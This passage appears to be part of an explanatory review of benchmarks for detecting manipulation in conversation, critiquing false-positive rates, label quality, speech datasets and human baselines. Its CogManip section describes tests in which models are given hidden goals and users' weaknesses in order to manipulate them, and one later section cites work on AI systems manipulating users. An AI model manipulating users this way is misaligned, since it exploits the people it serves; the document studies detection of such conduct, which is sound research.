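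In 2025, the paper's abstract described small models' performance as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and its conclusion suggested that oversight with smaller models was feasible. The abstract of the 2026 workshop version, on the *AI oversight* page of the research group Civic and Responsible AI, drops the comparison. It describes larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best detectors and calls for more work on small ones that could run on a device. The scores for presence support the revised version. The 84% figure for conversations with manipulative instructions is unchanged.

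Three of the same researchers had more success with a narrower question. They generated 630 conversations and tested whether models could distinguish product recommendations the user had requested from unrequested ones. According to Civic and Responsible AI, GPT-4 with worked examples was right 86% of the time, and a small BERT-like model with BiLSTM was right 79% of the time. A reader can usually tell from the transcript whether the user asked for a recommendation, without guessing at anyone's intent.

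### A model as the judge

*CogManip* uses a language model to measure manipulation by other models. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, the tested model has a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and writes its private reasoning before each reply. GPT-4o plays the user and also acts as the judge, reading both the replies and the reasoning and scoring 15 strategies from 0 to 10. The judge is instructed to count even one extra sympathetic sentence as manipulation if the reasoning shows a purpose behind it, and not to give zeros lightly.

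To check the judge, the researchers compared its scores with those of 14 human annotators. After rescaling, the correlation was 0.459. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores, though the researchers take the result as support for the judge's reliability. Rescaling also removes any overall difference in strictness, so the correlation can't show whether the judge reports too much manipulation.

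### Film dialogue read by synthetic voices

Chen and colleagues made their spoken collection, SpeechMentalManip, from dialogues in MentalManip's consensus subset. They had software from ElevenLabs read the lines rather than use the films' soundtracks, because the scripts have no timestamps to match them to the audio and many of the films can't be freely redistributed.

Each speaker was given one of six voices. The turns were generated separately and joined with 0.2-second pauses, so nobody interrupts or talks over anyone else. The voices range from a casual young American to characters called "Grandpa Spuds Oxley" and "Grandma Muffin", so a film villain's threat could be spoken in a voice that doesn't suit it.

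The recordings contain no real evidence of a speaker's intent beyond what is already in the script. The software generated speech from one line at a time, without information about what the character wanted, so any menace or warmth in a recording was inferred from the words. An actor who knew the character's aims could have conveyed them through the voice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic speech may not represent natural manipulation and present the collection as a controlled test.

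The test used Qwen2.5-Omni, a seven-billion-parameter Alibaba model that accepts audio. The model received four worked examples, two of them manipulative, and classified each clip five times, with the majority answer counted. It correctly identified 87 of 250 manipulative clips (34.8%) and correctly labeled 74 of the 90 other clips as non-manipulative (82.2%). Overall, it classified 161 of 340 clips correctly (47%), whereas always answering "manipulative" would have scored 74%.

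Chen and colleagues conclude that models miss much more manipulation in speech than in text. But their text results come from other researchers' tests of other models, mainly GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B. They don't report how Qwen2.5-Omni did on the written versions of the same dialogues, the comparison that would isolate the effect of speech. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller text model from the same family, also did poorly on the written dialogues, with a d′ of about 0.7, against 0.5 for Qwen2.5-Omni on the recordings. With only 90 harmless clips, a difference this small could easily be chance.

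### The models that were left out

Qwen2.5-Omni's low false positive rate is partly due to how Chen and colleagues chose the model. In preliminary trials, they also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and SALMONN, another model that accepts audio. Both often labelled harmless clips as manipulative, apparently in response to cues such as an agitated voice. The researchers decided that so many false positives would prevent a meaningful analysis, so they continued only with Qwen, which didn't have this bias.

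This is a defensible way to choose a model for studying which clips it gets wrong, but a poor basis for general claims about models and speech, such as the paper's statement that models show "high specificity" (few false positives) on audio. The researchers excluded two of the three models the paper names because those two produced too many false positives. A fairer summary is that some models flag far too much manipulation in speech and at least one flags too little, as also happens with text. The result therefore can't show that models are less likely to flag manipulation in speech than in text.

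The trials didn't test the models under equal conditions either. Gemini and SALMONN ran with their default instructions and could answer freely, while Qwen had to choose between two fixed answers. Restricting Gemini's answers in the same way might have reduced its false alarms. Chen and colleagues don't give error rates for the excluded models, so readers can't tell how bad the problem was, or whether either would have distinguished the two kinds of clip better than Qwen did.

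A strong tendency to answer "yes" would have cost Gemini 2.5 Pro little on ChatbotManip, where about three-quarters of the conversations are manipulative.

### Did Qwen react to the voices?

Qwen2.5-Omni also assigned a tactic to each clip it flagged. It labeled the 87 manipulative clips it detected as intimidation (43), persuasion or seduction (26), shaming (12), accusation (4) and playing the servant role (2). It never used the labels denial, evasion or rationalization. Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on sound, such as a stern voice for intimidation and a warm one for seduction, and overlooked tactics that depend on meaning.

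If so, the model should notice anger, which people express largely through the voice. But it never named "brandishing anger", although annotators applied that label more often than denial or evasion. The synthetic voices may not have sounded angry, or the model may have chosen "intimidation" instead. The prompt also gave only the tactics' names, without definitions.

Some of the model's false positives are easier to explain by the words than by the voices, because the lines look suspicious even in print. It marked "I'm in love with you. How do you like that?" as persuasion or seduction, and a line about coming up behind a woman and touching her neck as intimidation. Running the same model on the transcripts would show whether the voices made any difference.

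### What people heard

Chen and colleagues also asked eight student volunteers to judge 100 of the dialogues, half of them labelled manipulative in MentalManip. The volunteers judged the text and audio versions in separate batches, without seeing the original labels. The researchers took the majority verdict for each version and had other annotators settle ties. The table compares these verdicts, and Qwen's, with the original labels.

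| | Labelled manipulative, called manipulative | Labelled non-manipulative, called manipulative | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers reading | 31 of 50 (62%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 1.2 |
| Volunteers listening | 28 of 50 (56%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni listening | 87 of 250 (35%) | 16 of 90 (18%) | 0.5 |

The readers' verdicts matched 72% of the original labels, even though all three original annotators had agreed on these dialogues. The listeners' verdicts matched 56%. Half of the dialogues were manipulative, so guessing would match about 50% of the labels, and 56 out of 100 is not clearly better than that.

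Listening barely changed how many of the manipulative dialogues people recognised, but they called 22 of the harmless ones manipulative, compared with 9 when reading. The recordings therefore made people more suspicious, while Qwen, listening to the same kind of recordings, flagged few clips, whether manipulative or harmless. People and models erred in opposite directions, which Chen and colleagues obscure by describing both as showing "similar uncertainty" in speech.

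They think that tone and hesitation may reveal intentions that the original labels missed. That is hard to believe for these recordings, because software generated the tone without any information about the characters' intentions. A flat or oddly stressed reading could make an innocent line sound insincere, which would also explain why the listeners became more suspicious.

The study is small, and its description is inconsistent. According to the description, the dialogues were divided into ten batches for each format, and each volunteer received one batch of text and one of audio. Eight people with one batch each in each format can't cover ten batches, let alone provide several opinions on every dialogue.

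The agreement scores don't clearly show that speech is more ambiguous either. Because agreement varied widely between pairs of volunteers, Chen and colleagues report scores only for the four who agreed best in each format, which makes agreement look higher than it was among all eight. Within those groups, Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.526 for text to 0.422 for audio, but Fleiss' kappa barely changed, from 0.513 to 0.514.

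Chen and colleagues expect that labels based on the audio would raise Qwen's measured recall, though they haven't rescored it. Recall would rise if the clips labeled manipulative that Qwen missed were mostly ones that listeners also found harmless. But listeners would also relabel as manipulative many of the clips currently labeled harmless, and Qwen flagged few of those. If Qwen's verdicts were unrelated to which labels the listeners changed, its recall would fall slightly, from 35% to about 31%.

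## How much of the poor performance comes from the datasets?

Four large models that Gao and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 57% and 85% of the harmless dialogues from films (MentalManip) and web videos (ReaMent) as manipulative. The same models flagged at most 4 of the 81 harmless dialogues from courtrooms (LegalCon). Courtrooms differ from films in many ways, but researchers also chose the dialogues differently. They searched for conversations that looked manipulative for MentalManip and ReaMent, and selected passages by length for LegalCon.

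### Harmless dialogues that looked guilty

Wang and colleagues trained MentalManip's BERT filter partly on 914 harmless dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had wrongly flagged as manipulative. The filter therefore learned to discard the kind of dialogue GPT-4 Turbo usually misjudged, and the harmless dialogues that still got through were probably the most misleading. Testing a detector on them is like testing a spam filter on legitimate emails that two earlier filters had marked as spam.

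Some harmless dialogues entered MentalManip through the list of stock phrases instead, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many. In principle all of them could have, since the phrases matched 1,406 dialogues and the dataset has only 1,182 harmless ones.

The courtroom results support the objection. The table gives d′, which measures how well a model separates manipulative from harmless dialogues, regardless of any bias toward one label.

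| Model, plain prompt | Films | Web videos | Courtrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

All four models did best on the courtroom collection, the only one whose harmless dialogues were not selected for looking manipulative. But the courtroom figures depend on very few false positives, and one more would lower Claude Haiku 4.5's figure from 2.0 to 1.7. Supreme Court arguments may also be easy to recognise as harmless for reasons unrelated to how they were selected.

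The filter can make the test harder for every model, but it doesn't explain why later models flag so many more harmless dialogues than GPT-4 Turbo, which did the filtering. The filter should have hurt GPT-4 Turbo's results most, because the mistakes that got past BERT were GPT-4 Turbo's own. Yet GPT-4 Turbo flagged only 35% of MentalManip's harmless dialogues, far fewer than the four models in the table.

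Gao and colleagues added random dialogues to ReaMent that neither the stock phrases nor Llama-3-70B had flagged. This should have made it a fairer test, but the final test set probably contains few of them. When Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B as a detector, it classified only about 59 of the 671 test dialogues as non-manipulative, including 31 of the 199 harmless ones. If it classified them the same way as a filter, the random additions could make up at most 9% of the test set and 16% of its harmless dialogues. These limits are rough because its instructions as a filter may have been different.

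### False alarms in ordinary conversation

About 70% of the test dialogues in MentalManip and ReaMent are manipulative, although both groups of researchers say manipulation is rare in ordinary talk. That mix makes precision look much better than it would be in ordinary use. If R is recall, F the false positive rate and p the share of conversations that are manipulative, then:

precision = R × p / (R × p + F × (1 − p))

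GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 40% on film dialogue. If it kept those rates on 10,000 conversations of which 1% were manipulative, it would find 68 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 3,960 of the other 9,900. Only 1.7% of the 4,028 conversations it flagged would be manipulative.

That result depends heavily on the false positive rate, as the table shows for a recall of 68%:

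| False positive rate | Precision if 70% are manipulative | If 5% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 94% | 26% | 6% |
| 1% | 99% | 78% | 41% |

A false positive rate of 40% on dialogues that filters had picked out as suspicious is weak evidence about the rate on everyday conversation. GPT-4 Turbo's search of the film corpus is better evidence because it included ordinary scenes. Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and found that 464 (34%) were manipulative. With that precision and a recall of 68%, the false positive rate would be about 1.4% if 1% of film conversations were manipulative. It would reach 40% only if manipulation were common, at about 23% of film conversations.

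This estimate is rough because Wang and colleagues did the checks themselves and don't say how they chose the 1,378 dialogues. GPT-4 Turbo's recall across the whole corpus may also have been lower than 68%.

ReaMent supports the same conclusion. The dialogues its filters flagged, plus the random additions, totaled only 9,401 of the 102,000 in the original random sample. If a flag from either filter was enough to select a dialogue, Llama-3-70B flagged at most 9% of ordinary web-video conversations. In the later test, it flagged 84% of the harmless dialogues.

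Manipulation may also be more common than 1%. Annotators labelled 3,417 dialogues in the final collection as manipulative, which is already more than 3% of the original 102,000. But they might have labelled fewer if they had seen a more ordinary mix of dialogues, a risk that Khanna and colleagues' annotators warned about.

The 1.7% figure is therefore probably much too pessimistic. The filters may make the miss rates look too low, though, because manipulation that neither filter picked out was unlikely to get into either collection. To measure both errors properly, researchers would have to run a detector on unselected conversations and have people label a random sample of the ones it flagged and the ones it didn't.

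### A prompt that invites a "yes"

The first MentalManip prompt, meant to resemble a real user's question, asked whether a dialogue "contains elements of mental manipulation" and gave no definition. A single flattering remark might count as an element, so the wording makes it easy to answer "yes". Such a prompt is a reasonable test of what a model would tell a user, but it poorly measures whether the model could apply the annotators' definition.

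The students answered a question with the same wording, so the word "elements" can't by itself explain why the models said "yes" so much more often. But the students had been trained for the task.

Adding the definition to the prompt might not help much. The definition, read literally, covers a lot of honest persuasion, so a model that followed it could flag even more dialogues. It might be more useful to add examples of harmless persuasion, or a rule that a dialogue counts as manipulation only if the speaker is exploiting a weakness or hiding an aim.

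Sheshanarayana and colleagues worded their LegalCon prompt differently from Gao and colleagues, and the two studies also tested different models. To isolate the effect of wording, a study could give one model the same dialogues with several versions of the prompt, but neither study did this.

Fine-tuning offers indirect evidence about how much the prompt's wording matters, because a model trained on thousands of labelled dialogues can learn the annotators' standard from the labels instead of relying on the prompt. The best student model that Gao and colleagues trained still flagged 84 of 180 harmless film dialogues, compared with 144 for GPT-5 Chat. Some of that difference may come from learning the annotators' standard, but an unclear question can't explain the trained model's 84 remaining errors.

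### Do the labels limit how well a model can score?

The best accuracy on MentalManip's consensus subset was 76.8% in the original 2024 paper and 78.6% for Gao and colleagues' best model in January 2026. On a test set of 583 dialogues, that is about ten more correct answers, which could easily be chance. But Abdidizaji and colleagues had already reported 82.6% in 2025 for a small model that first learned to find the manipulative lines, so inconsistent labels were not keeping scores below 79%.

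Human performance would be a useful reference point, but the two most readily available figures aren't true ceilings. Any two MentalManip annotators agreed on about 82% of dialogues, but that figure covers all 4,000, including the disputed ones. On the consensus subset, each annotator would score 100% because it contains only dialogues on which all three agreed.

The other figure is 85%, the score that people applying to annotate ReaMent needed on 100 dialogues from the consensus subset. All twelve annotators reached it, so people can do at least that well. But Gao and colleagues don't report how many applicants failed or how high the successful ones scored. Luck also matters on a test of 100 items, since someone who would match 82% of the labels in the long run has roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring 85 or more.

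A better reference point is how often a fourth student, trained like the first three, would agree with their unanimous verdict. The published votes are enough to estimate this. Suppose a share *p* of such students would call a given dialogue manipulative. If they judge independently:

- Three students all agree with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³, which equals 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*).
- Four students all agree with probability *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴, which equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*²(1 − *p*)².

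Three students agreed on 72.9% of the dialogues, so the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0904. The average of its square is at least 0.0904², or 0.0082. It is at most 0.0904/4, or 0.0226, because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter. Four students would therefore all agree on between 65.5% and 68.4% of dialogues. Dividing these figures by 72.9% gives the share of consensus labels that the fourth student would match, which is between 90% and 94%.

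The same calculation for ReaMent gives 87% to 92%, while the best model scored 81%. These ranges could be a little high if the quality reviews removed disputed dialogues. Even so, the annotators' inconsistency leaves a gap of several points or more unexplained.

People who hadn't gone through the same training did much worse. The volunteers who read transcripts for Chen and colleagues would have matched about 68% of the labels, give or take ten points, if they had seen manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues in the same proportions as in the consensus subset. GPT-5 Chat scored 72.6%, but it did so by answering "yes" to almost everything. The volunteers were better at telling the two kinds of dialogue apart, with a d′ of 1.2 against the model's 0.9.

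The labels therefore seem to follow a standard that people can learn but don't necessarily start with. A model with a plain prompt is in much the same position as the volunteers, and some of its "errors" come from a different idea of manipulation. Fine-tuned models have been trained on the labels, so this difference explains fewer of their errors.

Some labels may also be wrong because the annotators became oversensitive. The students said that long sessions made them see manipulation everywhere, so some of the manipulation that the models missed may not have been there. But the same oversensitivity makes bad labels a less likely explanation for false positives. If three students who were inclined to see manipulation all found none, the dialogue was probably harmless, yet GPT-5 Chat flagged 80% of such dialogues.

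The consensus subsets also make the models look better in one respect. They leave out the dialogues that people found hardest to judge (27% of MentalManip and 33% of ReaMent), which a detector in ordinary use would also have to classify.

### What a few lines leave out

MentalManip's dialogues average six or seven utterances, and ReaMent's about four turns. Whether a dialogue is manipulative often depends on what happened before it, such as whether a promise was made or whether this is the tenth argument about the same friend. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which discusses how an AI system might manipulate its users, notes that wider context is sometimes needed to judge an example. For example, playing on someone's fears may not be manipulative if what they want to do really is dangerous.

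The annotators read the same short excerpts as the models, so missing history doesn't necessarily put the models at a disadvantage. But without that history, the labels record only whether a passage looks manipulative. This may differ from whether the speaker was manipulating anyone, so a model could score perfectly and still be wrong about the relationship.

MentalManip's student annotators also had to answer "yes" or "no" to the main question, though they could choose "cannot decide" for tactics and vulnerabilities. Szczęsny and colleagues offered a "hard to assess" option throughout their collection about teenagers. Annotators chose it in about 45% of their answers on whether the target gave in, but in only about 1% of those on how clearly influence was present. Readers seem willing to judge influence from a short text even when they can't tell what the outcome was. Some of the texts are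 single utterances, which couldn't have shown the outcome.

Film dialogue creates another problem because some readers know the rest of the story. Wang and colleagues removed the speakers' names but left names inside the lines. One dialogue mentions both "Logan" and "Wolverine", which is enough to identify the X-Men films. In the dialogue where one speaker promises the other that they would be happy together, the frightened speaker says the name "Telly". This dialogue appears to come from *Kids* (1995), whose main character, Telly, habitually seduces virgins, so anyone who recognised the film would know not to trust him.

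Some annotators recognised films, and language models were probably trained on many of the scripts, plot summaries and reviews online. Recognition could help a model match the label of an annotator who also knew the plot, or lead it to flag an innocent scene because the speaker is a famous villain. All four large models distinguished manipulative from non-manipulative dialogues better in films than in web videos. Recognition may have helped, but the web-video dialogues are also automatic transcripts, which are messier. Changing the names and rewording the lines in the film dialogues would help to tell these explanations apart.

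The labels themselves have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. GPT-5 Chat's accuracy of 72.6% gives little sign that it benefited. If either kind of familiarity helped, the scores overstate the models' real ability.

### Whose judgment do the labels record?

Students labelled MentalManip, MultiManip and ReaMent. The students may judge a quarrel between flatmates well, but many will have less experience than older adults of marriage, raising children or caring for an ageing parent. A counsellor, or someone who has left a controlling partner, might notice different things.

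There is no clear sign that men and women labelled MentalManip differently, though only three of its 17 annotators were men, too few to settle it. Pairs of women agreed on 82% of their shared dialogues, mixed pairs on 83% and pairs of men on 91%. If men and women had applied different standards, mixed pairs should have agreed less often than both kinds of same-sex pair, but they agreed slightly more often than pairs of women. The same comparison can't be made for age, because all the annotators were college students.

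Research on related tasks gives some reason for concern about the labels. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators' characteristics shaped their judgments of hate speech and toxicity. It distinguishes disagreement that better instructions could reduce from disagreement that comes from who the annotators are. It also criticises studies that consider only one characteristic at a time, such as race, even though people's identities overlap.

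Szczęsny and colleagues drew their annotators from five groups and published every individual annotation, so other researchers can compare the groups. They warn against treating the answers as representative of teenagers or parents in general, because each group had only five people.

Keeping each annotator's answer also lets researchers train models on "soft" labels. If two of three annotators see manipulation, the soft label is 0.67, whereas a majority vote gives "yes". *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) recommends soft labels for emotions, where people also disagree for good reasons, and proposes measures for scoring models against these labels. A detector trained on soft labels could show users when readers would probably disagree about whether a conversation is manipulative.

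Soft labels have drawbacks, however. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested them on detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on soft labels matched annotators better on disputed comments but worse on comments where annotators agreed, and they predicted disagreement on more comments than annotators had disputed. They were also only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at predicting which comments people would disagree about. MentalManip's 1,085 dialogues with split votes would allow a similar test for manipulation. But with three votes per dialogue, the soft label can take only four values, and one student's mistaken vote can change it by a third.
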